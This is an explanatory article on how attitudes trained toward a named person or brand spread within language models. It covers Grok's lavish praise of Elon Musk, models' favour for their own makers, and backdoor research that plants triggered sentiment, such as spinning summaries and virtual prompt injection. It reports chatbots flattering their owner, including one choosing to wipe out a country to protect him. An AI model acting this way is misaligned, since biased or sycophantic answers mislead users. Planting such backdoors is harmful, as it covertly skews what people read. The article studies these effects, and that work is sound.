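# How attitudes trained toward a named person or brand spread to unrelated contexts

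## What it means for a trained attitude to spread

The people who build or adapt a large language model, a program that produces text, can train it on purpose or by accident to favour or disfavour an entity, meaning a named person, company, product, place or group. An *attitude* here is the model's consistent tendency to speak or choose for or against an entity, and the word implies nothing about feelings. Some attitudes are deliberate, as when a retailer wants its shopping assistant to recommend the house brand. Others are discovered only after the public starts using the model, as happened when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Musk.

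A trained attitude *spreads* when it changes the model's behaviour outside the kind of question used in training. It may instead affect only answers to that kind of question.

### How a model acquires an attitude

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one openly published model family, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Midtraining, a further round on documents chosen to strengthen particular skills, used another 100 billion. What the model learns about a coffee brand at this point depends on what people have written about the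 brand.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to produce similar responses. LoRA, a variant that takes less compute, trains a small add-on to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and leaves the rest fixed. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), as fine-tuning directly on a chosen and a rejected answer, so that the chosen one becomes more likely.

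In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences. It can also come from fixed rules that check the output against a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains.

A system prompt is a block of instructions, usually from the company running the model, that comes before the user's message. It changes no weights and affects the model only while it is there.

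None of these methods specifies where a learned behaviour should end. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand exchanges that praise the taste of Tarnbrook, a fictional coffee brand. Those exchanges are consistent with a model that rates Tarnbrook's coffee highly and is otherwise unchanged, but they are equally consistent with one that approves of everything Tarnbrook does, or one that gushes about any product. Unless someone deliberately adds such examples, none show the model being neutral about Tarnbrook's labour record. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Model Spec Midtraining* about a set of chats expressing preferences among cheeses, which could reflect a liking for cheap things, a liking for American things, or a preference that applies only to cheese.

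When the training data doesn't show whether an attitude should spread, the outcome depends on which solution training reaches most easily, and that can be the broad one. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model learned only the narrow behaviour when a penalty was added to the training, but that the general version fitted the data better and was more robust to perturbation. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the broad effect.

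Training a behaviour under one system prompt does not reliably confine it to that prompt either. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The rewards applied only under the Nerdy system prompt, but as goblin mentions became more frequent under that prompt during training, they also increased without it, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that behaviours stay "neatly scoped" to the condition that produced them. Later fine-tuning data also included some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins, which gave the habit a second way to spread.

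### Four distances

It helps to sort test questions by how much they share with the training questions. For the model that learned to praise the taste of Tarnbrook coffee, there are four cases:

1. New questions of the trained kind. "Is Tarnbrook's dark roast too bitter for a beginner?" The wording is new but the subject is still taste. Praise here is ordinary learning, presumably what the developer wanted, and it serves as the reference point for everything further out.
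2. Unrelated attributes of the same entity. "Does Tarnbrook treat its warehouse staff well?" Nothing about flavour bears on the answer.
3. Other entities. "How good is the coffee from the roaster next door?" The rival may sink in the model's answers, or it may rise, if the model has picked up a habit of praising coffee companies in general.
4. Prompts that never mention the entity. "Write a scene in which two sisters meet after ten years." A Tarnbrook cup on the table would be a visible sign. A less visible one would be an answer about import tariffs that happens to suit coffee roasters.

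One would expect an attitude to weaken along this list, and some evidence supports this. In *Spillover model organism*, an entry on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cds-jb fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 48 artificial documents asserting that birdwatching is boring. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give some trait in order to study it.) Forced-choice questions then covered subjects increasingly distant from birdwatching, on a planned scale from moth trapping through fishing and stamp collecting to skydiving. The model gave the "boring" answer with an average probability of 0.57 on subjects close to birdwatching and 0.03 on distant ones.

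An untrained model might well call stamp collecting boring more readily than skydiving, so some of that slope could have existed before training. Also, an effect that fades on average with distance from the trained topics can still appear far from them. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less as questions moved away from the trained topics, yet the training still changed their behaviour on a separate test of gender bias.

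### A simple measure

The worry about stamp collecting has an easy remedy, which is to subtract what the untrained model does. cds-jb, in *Spillover Model Organisms*, publishes exactly that difference for a larger collection of 2,783 narrowly trained models. Dividing the change on some other kind of question by the change on the trained kind gives a spread ratio:

spread ratio = (trained − untrained, off target) ÷ (trained − untrained, on target)

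A ratio of 0 means the attitude did not spread, and 1 means answers to the other questions shifted as much as answers to the trained ones. A negative ratio means they shifted in the opposite direction. The figures below are invented. The percentages are shares of favourable answers, except in the last row, which counts stories that mention Tarnbrook favourably.

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Change (points) | Spread ratio |
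|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste of Tarnbrook coffee (on target) | 20% | 90% | +70 | – |
| Tarnbrook as an employer | 30% | 65% | +35 | 0.50 |
| Taste of a rival's coffee | 40% | 33% | −7 | −0.10 |
| Stories, no brand in the prompt | 0% | 7% | +7 | 0.10 |

Half of the trained change has carried over to Tarnbrook's conduct as an employer. Dividing 65 by 90 without the subtraction would have given 0.72. The rival's figure has fallen slightly. The ratio in the last row is only 0.10, but a company whose model put a brand in 7% of its short stories would probably find that the most embarrassing result in the table.

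Other measures can give a different impression. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures spread between system prompts by subtracting the behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. This difference is easy to interpret when the model has learned the behaviour well. But a model at 90% under the training prompt and 80% elsewhere has a difference of 10 points, and so does one at 15% and 5%, which has hardly learned the behaviour. Relative growth, the comparison OpenAI made for its goblins, can also differ sharply from the spread ratio. If a word went from 1% to 10% of answers under one prompt and from 0.1% to 1% without it (invented figures again), both rates would have grown tenfold, while the spread ratio would be 0.10.

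The ratio has its own weakness near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, varying how strongly each model learned the behaviour. They found that the behaviour's rate inside the trained subject has a nearly linear relationship with its rate outside, once both rates go through a probit transform. The transform converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 98% counts about as much as the step from 50% to 84%.

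Suppose the off-target position is always half the on-target position, minus one, and the untrained model shows almost none of the behaviour. Training to 50% on target then gives 16% off target, a spread ratio of about 0.32. Training to 98% on target gives 50% off target, a ratio of about 0.51. The ratio rises because the training is stronger, even though the relationship between the two kinds of question stays the same. So spread ratios are safest for comparing models that learned the trained behaviour about equally well.

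### Three confounds

Even a well-measured change may not be the spread of an attitude toward the entity.

First, the model may have learned to voice opinions in general. Many chat models decline to name favourites, and training one on a thousand exchanges that praise a coffee also removes that reluctance. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, then asked both about politics. Both copies' answers differed from the untrained model's, but they mostly shifted in the same direction, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. For example, both became more supportive of the right to bear arms. If Terry had trained only the southern copy, that shift would have looked like the conservative turn Terry had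 predicted. Terry accepts that much of the effect may come from the models having learned to express opinions.

A second model trained on a different entity is therefore almost essential. Suppose a copy trained to praise a tea brand calls Tarnbrook a good employer in 50% of its answers, compared with 30% for the untrained model. Then 20 of the 35 points in the table would appear without any training on Tarnbrook.

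Training may also have made the model less coherent. As answers to a yes-or-no question become more random, the rate of either answer moves toward 50%, so a rate that starts at 30% can rise a long way without any attitude causing it, though not to 65%. This kind of damage can also look like spread to prompts that never mention the entity. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models from AuditBench, a set of models with hidden quirks, some of them learned from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from one group of these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of those completions, 41% of the mentions had no connection to the prompt. A Tarnbrook cup in a short story could likewise be a scrap of training text.

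It is less clear how damaged these models are in general. Arcadia Alignment also reported less coherent preferences, weaker instruction-following and broken reasoning. One of AuditBench's developers replied that a training format without reasoning probably explained the broken reasoning, and another commenter thought most of the remaining evidence was weak. The evidence for leakage looks stronger, since a separate group of researchers reported finding it in many other public model organisms.

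Incoherence cannot explain every case of spread, though. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier model fine-tuned on insecure code gave incoherent answers 33% of the time and misaligned answers 6% of the time. Newer models trained on harmful advice were incoherent in under 1% of answers and misaligned in 18 to 39%. Researchers usually discard degenerate answers, but their thresholds can be lenient. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, drop an evaluation only when at least a quarter of the answers are degenerate.

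The last confound is the system prompt, which can create an apparent attitude or hide much of one that is in the weights. Zhao and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 76.1% without any fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model to accept every such request, a prompt telling it to refuse lowered its acceptance rate to 26.2%.

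A prompt can change the attitude a model expresses without mentioning that attitude. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has better vibes. They posed some questions alone and others as part of a writing task. Compared with their average across the tasks, all five models leaned further toward countries of the Global South when the task was a video blog script, and further toward the Global North when there was no task.

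Web search can also affect which brands a model recommends. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) points out that an answer based on freshly fetched documents inherits the search layer's ranking, which can differ from what the model recalls from training. Switching search off separates the two effects. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested this in *The Popular Get More Popular*, using shopping questions for the Italian market. A brand that people looked up on Google ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. The tilt toward famous brands was evidently in the weights, though one of the three systems searched in only 44% of the calls where it could. Adding a few sentences describing a thrifty buyer weakened the tilt from 0.98 more answers per hundred to 0.80.

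A researcher with an open model can remove the system prompt, turn off search and ask the trained and untrained versions the same questions. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually has no untrained version to compare it with and may not know what the system prompt contains.

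## Grok's praise of Elon Musk, and models' favour for their own makers

Grok's praise of Elon Musk is probably the most widely reported case of a chatbot favouring one person. Musk's company xAI offers Grok as a private chat assistant, as an account on the social network X that anyone can tag in a public thread, and through an API that lets other programs send it questions. For a short time in November 2025, the X account ranked Musk above almost everyone users compared him with. Outsiders have to infer the cause from what the account wrote and when, and from how other versions of Grok answered similar questions.

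### What the account wrote

xAI released a new model, Grok 4.1, on 17 November 2025. Within days users on X noticed that Musk came out on top in nearly any field they named, as the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James* reported. Asked whether Musk or James, the basketball player, was fitter, the account conceded that James "dominates in raw athleticism". It then gave Musk the edge in "holistic fitness", because he keeps up working weeks of 80 to 100 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* quotes that reply, along with one that preferred Musk to Tom Cruise as a film star. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists more. Musk was smarter than Albert Einstein and would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. He would also have been a better pick than the quarterback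 Peyton Manning in the National Football League's 1998 draft.

Several of Grok's replies acknowledge the ordinary meaning of the question, replace it with one under which rockets and electric cars count, and then declare Musk the winner. According to Gizmodo, when a user asked for a crude anatomical comparison between Musk and the actor Willem Dafoe, the reply called the question "speculative at best" and then said that true size lies in contributions to humanity.

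Some of the comparisons Grok decided in Musk's favour were unflattering. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reported that Grok also ranked him above Hitler at conquering Europe. According to The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, the account, if pressed, ranked Musk first at eating excrement, though it steered back toward his rockets. It said he would be "unstoppable" at murder if he ever tried it. These answers fit a rule like "Musk wins the comparison" better than a rule like "speak well of Musk", though a model might learn the first by way of the second.

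Grok also favoured Musk in choices that had nothing to do with anyone's talents. The Daily Dot reproduced an exchange in which a user offered Grok a switch that would either wipe out Slovakia or disable Musk's brain, and Grok chose to wipe out Slovakia.

Most of these prompts named Musk, but at least one did not. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that when the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked the Grok account to name the single greatest person in history, it named Musk, citing reusable rockets, electric vehicles, neural interfaces and safe AI. Grok therefore favoured Musk when describing traits unrelated to his companies, when judging his rivals, and when answering a prompt that never mentioned him. Outsiders do not know whether xAI's training data praised Musk at all, or for what, so they cannot compare these answers with the trained behaviour to compute a spread ratio.

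Grok did not always favour Musk. One user described a baseball game that would be decided in the last inning and asked whether to send Kyle Schwarber, Shohei Ohtani or Musk to bat. Grok chose Ohtani, "hands down", in the reply that EssentiallySports quotes. It isn't obvious why Grok chose Ohtani over Musk when it had chosen Musk over Manning and the pitcher Randy Johnson. The difference could be due to chance, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next and the press reports give single replies.

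The private assistant also seemed more level-headed. When The Verge's reporter asked it to compare the two men, it answered that James "has a significantly better physique than Elon Musk". This verdict differs from the public account's, but it is only one comparison, and the public account had also conceded James's athleticism before changing the subject to stamina at work.

Grok's posts then began to disappear. Gizmodo reported that individual replies went first, and then the whole account went offline and was still offline the next morning. Engadget asked xAI why the posts were gone, among other questions, and xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". After Musk commented publicly, a user asked how Musk compared with everyone else in the world. Grok gave what The Independent called a more muted answer, placing his intelligence among the top ten minds in history.

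### Musk's explanation

Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok "into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model produces something its makers tried to prevent. The Daily Beast objected that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked. Engadget also said the questions looked straightforward.

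Musk is partly right. eWeek reports that once users had seen the pattern, they tried increasingly pointed match-ups, and a request to rank people at drinking urine can only be meant to get an embarrassing answer. The published replies are therefore a selection of the funniest ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often Grok favoured Musk.

But even a leading question has to draw on an existing tendency, and users evidently found one in Grok and then had fun with it. "Who is fitter, LeBron James or Elon Musk?" has an easy answer, and its wording does not push toward the wrong one. Suzdaltsev's question is not leading at all.

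Search could have made the episode worse, which allows a more charitable version of Musk's account. It could not have started the episode, because the first such posts had to exist before Grok could find them. By 20 November X was full of posts that rated Musk above everyone else at everything, and a model that searches X might have found them and produced more. xAI had described a similar problem in July 2025, when it explained that its earlier model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

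### Weights, prompt or search

Grok's replies on X depend on the model's weights, the system prompt, and whatever the model looks up or finds in the thread. The timing suggests that something changed in mid-November, but it does not show which of these was responsible. The Verge reported on 20 November that xAI had updated its published system prompts three days earlier. Grok 4.1 came out that same day, so the model and its instructions changed together.

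The weeks before the release are a little more informative, and give some evidence that the prompt caused the praise. According to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X rolls out Grok 4.1 model, end-to-end encrypted Chat*, xAI had already run Grok 4.1 silently on live traffic from 1 to 14 November. If the new weights were enough to cause the praise, we might expect someone to have noticed it during those two weeks, but the reports date it to the days after the launch. The evidence is weak because the trial may have reached few users or left out the public account, and people may not have thought to ask the kind of question that drew the praise, such as whether Musk could beat up Mike Tyson.

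The published prompts contain no obvious cause of the praise. The additions that The Verge describes banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok posts. An instruction to ignore Musk's opinions would be unlikely to produce the praise. It would not prevent it either, because the claim that he is fitter than LeBron James does not depend on his opinions.

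A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic replies partly on a line in Grok's system prompt. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. At the time, xAI copied its prompts to the public page by hand. The lack of an instruction to admire Musk in the published prompts is therefore only weak evidence that Grok was not given one.

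The contrast between the public account and the private assistant suggests that the prompt explains the difference. xAI publishes prompts for both, so the two may well have run on different instructions. But Grok 4.1 also came in two configurations, one that reasons before answering and one that responds directly, and it is unclear which produced these answers.

The speed of the recovery also leaves it unclear whether the behaviour came from the prompt or the weights. A quick fix suggests a prompt change, because editing a prompt takes minutes and retraining usually takes longer. But a new prompt can also mask a habit in the weights, as happened when Zhao and colleagues told a model fine-tuned for compliance to refuse.

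The best evidence that the weights were involved comes from outside X. In January 2026, two months after the incident, The Decoder tried an interactive demo from CivAI. One multiple-choice question asked models to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of AI companies: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Musk. In ten runs, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 picked Musk every time, with Grok 4.1 Fast citing his "visionary role in creating me". The older Grok-3 picked Gandhi. Every model was asked the same question, and no user was goading them.

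So at least two of xAI's newer models favoured Musk in a setting unrelated to the account on X. A one-off slip in that account's prompt is therefore an incomplete explanation. This does not quite establish that the favour was in the weights, because API requests to Grok may also come with hidden instructions, a problem the election study below encountered.

xAI's own *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) offers another clue, though people can easily misread it. It gives a sycophancy rate of 0.19 for the reasoning configuration and 0.23 for the other, up from 0.07 for Grok 4. The test behind these numbers measures whether a model gives in when a user suggests a wrong answer, for example that baking soda contains nitrogen. It does not measure flattery of Musk.

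Deference to users may explain part of the praise. Someone who asks whether Musk could beat Superman seems to be hoping for a yes, and a model that is three times as likely to go along with users might give one. But deference should also lead the model to criticise Musk when a user plainly hopes for criticism. Nor does it explain why the model would choose Musk ten times out of ten on a multiple-choice question with no hint in it.

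The model card describes the training only in general terms, as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning based on human feedback, checkable answers and grades from other models. Any of these methods could have rewarded praise of Musk, on purpose or not, but nothing in the card suggests that xAI tested for it.

### Grok on Musk before and after

Grok had earlier been critical of Musk. In November 2024 it named him as one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X. In January 2025, when users asked for a yes or no on whether he was a good person, it answered no. When Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, asked for reasons, it listed working conditions at Tesla, his settlement of securities fraud charges and his spreading of misinformation about COVID-19, though it also gave him some credit for innovation.

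Grok 4, released in July, treated Musk as an authority. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. On the first attempt, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering.

xAI's explanation of this is the most useful thing the company has published about Grok and Musk. As Willison quotes it, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". On this account the deference came from an inference about identity and did not require any fondness for Musk. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to form its own view, and stated that consulting Musk's opinions was wrong for a truth-seeking AI, according to The Decoder (2025).

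By November 2026 Grok was again writing things that Musk would presumably dislike. When he replied to a racist meme on X and asked Grok whether its claims were true, Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Landymore (2026) reports in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that Grok answered yes, quoted the account's posts, and added that Musk had replied to the account and shared its posts several times before.

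These episodes are hard to compare because they involve different models and different kinds of question. In January 2025 Grok was asked for a moral verdict, in July for a political opinion, and in November 2026 for a fact that anyone could look up. A model might well favour Musk and still report correctly whom he replies to. The episodes do show that xAI's ownership alone does not make every version of Grok praise Musk on every question.

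### The election study

Two weeks before the praise episode, Grok seemed not to favour Musk's politics, though one might expect it to if it had picked up a general loyalty to him. On 4 November 2025, an election day, users posted screenshots in which Grok, shown a sample ballot, recommended the Democrats. The conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained about these answers, but when its own writer asked about Virginia and New York, Grok gave no specific recommendation. xAI was silently testing Grok 4.1 at the time, so either the old model or the new one may have written those answers.

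A much larger test appeared on 21 October 2026, when the research team Convovo published *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, a study of that year's races for Congress and state governor. The team queried Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol through their APIs, with web search on. For each of 479 races, the team gave the models only the name of the race, asked whom to vote for, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Each model answered every question three times.

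林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, recalculated the main figures from Convovo's public data. Grok named a Democrat or a Republican in 1,038 of its 1,437 answers, and 952 of those (91.7%) were Republicans. GPT named a Democrat or a Republican in 1,111 answers and chose the Democrat in 97.4% of them. The 92% reported in headlines excludes Grok's 375 refusals and a few answers naming other candidates. Grok named Republicans in about 66% of all 1,437 answers.

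Convovo then switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, whereas GPT did so in 43. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports a similar result from a run of 30 races without search. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three, while GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times.

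Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, concluded that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. Those sources lean conservative. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers cited a conservative Christian voting guide, 23% cited the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, and 41% cited X.

Parikh's reading is plausible for GPT, which kept choosing Democrats without web search. It seems premature for Grok, because a refusal could either hide a preference or reflect the lack of one, and three answers out of 30 are too few to show which way Grok would lean if it did not refuse. The large test without search also changed two things at once, by removing web access and supplying the candidates' names and parties.

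The model chooses what to search for and which results to rely on. If training has taught it to consult a conservative voting guide, the political lean is in its weights, even though it appears only when search is on. Similarly, Grok 4 found Musk's opinions on X in July 2025, but its tendency to look for them came from the model itself.

Convovo added no system prompt, but every API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra input tokens that the team could neither read nor remove. These tokens may be instructions or just harmless formatting. Either way, the researchers could not use the API to test the model without added input.

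The study is indirect evidence about attitudes toward Musk. By Begeek's count, Musk has backed Republican candidates with more than $445 million, so a model loyal to him would lean Republican, but so would a model that relied on conservative sources and had no attitude toward him.

### Models that favour whoever they are told they are

xAI's explanation from July 2025 raises a question that others could test on models other than Grok: does a model start to favour its maker merely because it knows who its maker is? Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, investigated this with 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries on eight models.

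Most of the experiments use a word-association task. The prompt gives the model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words, some strongly positive (love, peace, wonderful) and some strongly negative (hate, war, terrible). The model writes one of the two names after each word. The score is the percentage of words it sorts in its own favour, with its own name after positive words and the rival's after negative ones. A score of 50% means no preference.

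Lehr and colleagues first ran the task on the public websites of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with 80 queries for each pairing. All three models favoured themselves, with scores between 87% and 98%. When the team repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, it scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither reliably different from chance.

The reason was that the API version had not been told its name. A model's website supplies a system prompt that identifies the model, but the API supplied none. When asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered that it was Claude 2.0. This let the researchers assign identities. With one line in the system prompt, they told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either who they were or that they were a rival model. They then measured preferences between model names, between the companies behind them, and between the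 companies' chief executives, with 240 queries per condition.

Each cell in the table gives two scores in favour of the tested model's real side. The first is for prompts that gave the model's true identity, and the second is for prompts that falsely identified it as the rival.

| Tested model and rival | Model name | Company | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 38% → 9% |
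| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% → 0% | 91% → 8% | 80% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% → 56% | 85% → 44% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% → 12% | 74% → 13% | 97% → 96% |
| Average change | −76 points | −68 points | −11 points |

GPT-4o's preference between model names reversed almost completely when it was told that it was Gemini, and it gave Gemini nearly all the good words. Gemini 2.0 Flash ended up nearly indifferent between Gemini and GPT, and it disfavoured Gemini when told that it was Claude.

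Most of the effect carries over to the company, but little of it reaches the chief executive. The average change for companies is about 0.9 times the change for model names, while the average for chief executives is about 0.15 times that change. (These figures resemble spread ratios, except that they measure the effect of a line in the prompt instead of training.) Reputation seems to matter more for the executives. Even when GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to its own company's Sam Altman, and Gemini favoured Pichai regardless of the prompt. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models' existing associations with better-known people keep the result from changing much.

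The effect does not require the model to have been trained on text about the favoured entity. The researchers invented a language model called Kingo and its maker, Ramp AI, so no training data could have praised either one. Models told in the prompt that they were Kingo still favoured Kingo, and they strongly preferred Ramp AI to real companies.

The effect sizes need some care. Lehr and colleagues report Cohen's d, which here is

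d = (average score − 50%) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores)

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. The website tests gave values from 1.1 to 5.2, and GPT-4o's preference for Gemini when it was told it was Gemini reached 37.5 in magnitude. The very large values mostly reflect how consistently a model answers. The score behind the 37.5 averaged 0.2%, with a standard deviation that works out to only about 1.3 points. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects differences between individuals, but here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, which is often hardly at all. A forced choice adds to the consistency, because a slight lean can tip every word on the list the same way.

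More practical tests give a better idea of the size of this bias. Models used seven-point scales to rate a security product, a medical chatbot, and a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. Under its real identity as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. If one rating of each kind is picked at random, the rating for the matching option is higher about 66% of the time. That is a modest bias, but it could matter if a company used a model to screen thousands of applicants.

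A model asked to be ChatGPT may simply be playing a character who likes ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. This isn't decisive, since a model playing a character could stay in character while claiming to be fair. Their control with no assigned identity is more persuasive, because both models still matched words like "me" and "myself" with the good words. The link between self and good was therefore there before any role was assigned. Human writing may well contain the same link, which would make it unsurprising in a model trained on that writing.

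The team also told models "You are not ChatGPT" to test whether just mentioning the name caused the preference for GPT seen with "You are ChatGPT". This prompt did not produce that preference, and it often strengthened the preference for the rival.

### Would this explain Grok?

The experiments make one explanation of the November episode credible. A system prompt tells the model that it is Grok, made by xAI. The model already associates itself with good things, and it extends this association to its company and, more weakly, to the company's head. Grok could then praise Musk without anyone at xAI having instructed or trained it to do so. xAI's explanation of the searches and Grok 4.1 Fast's explanation of its favourite person both go through the same steps, from "I am Grok" to "xAI" to "Musk", although a model's stated reason for an answer may not be its cause. The experiments also show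 how one line of text can make the same model behave differently on a website and through an API, which would fit the gap between the public and private versions of Grok.

The last step, to the chief executive, is the weakest in the data, but it would have to be the strongest to explain Grok's praise of Musk. GPT-4o did not even put Altman ahead of Pichai, let alone ahead of LeBron James. Musk is far better known than Altman or Pichai, and people's writing ties him more closely to his company, so the link could be stronger. But much of what people write about him is hostile, and Lehr and colleagues say that existing associations with a person limit the effect of identity.

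Earlier versions of Grok also count against this explanation. Grok called Musk a bad person in January 2025, and Grok-3 preferred Gandhi to Musk. Those models could probably also identify themselves as Grok. If so, that was not enough to make them favour Musk, and something in the later models' training or instructions must have been different. The cause might have been a stronger identification as Grok, a more direct reward for praising Musk, or a general tendency to give bold answers.

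The tasks also differ in whether they have a right answer. Whether Musk is fitter than a professional athlete has one, but sorting "wonderful" and "terrible" between two company names does not, so a faint association can determine the result. Lehr and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in this kind of word-sorting task but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs.

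None of the models they name is a Grok model. An obvious test would be to tell Grok 4.1 that it is Claude, made by Anthropic, and ask it about LeBron James again, then tell Claude that it is Grok and ask it the same question. If Musk lost his lead in the first case and gained one in the second, the favour would come mostly from the identity the model was given. If Grok still praised him under another name, the favour would be attached to Musk himself, and training would be the likelier source. An outsider would have trouble running the Grok half of the test cleanly if hidden text, like the 1,240 tokens that Convovo found, already identifies the model as Grok, because the two identities would conflict.

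## Sentiment attached to a name: planted in experiments, suspected in DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders could see Grok's attitude toward Musk but not the training behind it. Researchers who plant an attitude in a model know which name and sentiment they trained, so they can check whether the attitude spreads beyond what they trained. Such experiments go back at least to 2021. The early ones come from computer security, where researchers worry that someone could slip a political or commercial slant into a model that other people then use in good faith.

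### A word that changes the tone

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained small summarisation, translation and text-continuation models to "spin" their output whenever the input contained a chosen word, called the trigger. One model wrote favourable summaries of news articles that contained the trigger and ordinary summaries of the rest. A separate sentiment classifier graded its output during training, so it did not need examples of favourable summaries.

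In most of the tests the trigger was the word "Bolshevik", which replaced a name in the article. With the trigger present, the share of summaries that the classifier rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. Without it the share was 40.3%, almost the same as before training. The summaries' word overlap with human-written ones fell only slightly, from 41.7 to 40.2 on a standard 100-point score.

The model had learned to sound positive whenever the trigger word was present, whatever it was writing about, which is not quite an attitude toward Bolsheviks. One test article containing the trigger was about a lion that had escaped from a wildlife park, and the spun summary praised the lion, beginning "A badass lion has escaped".

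The training also penalised positive output on texts without the trigger, to keep the sentiment from spreading to them. This sometimes pushed positive output on those texts below its original rate. In a model trained to continue news articles, the share of positive output rose from 48.3% to 94.4% with the trigger but fell to 34.8% without it, a spread ratio of about −0.29. For patent summaries, the positive share rose from 83.6% to 91.7% with the trigger but fell to 44.3% without it, so the side effect was much larger than the intended one.

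### Negative answers about Joe Biden

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, brought the idea to models that answer users' questions. The goal of virtual prompt injection is a model that behaves as if a hidden instruction accompanied certain questions, although nobody has added one:

answer to question x = the normal answer to "x + hidden instruction" if x concerns the target topic, and the normal answer to x otherwise

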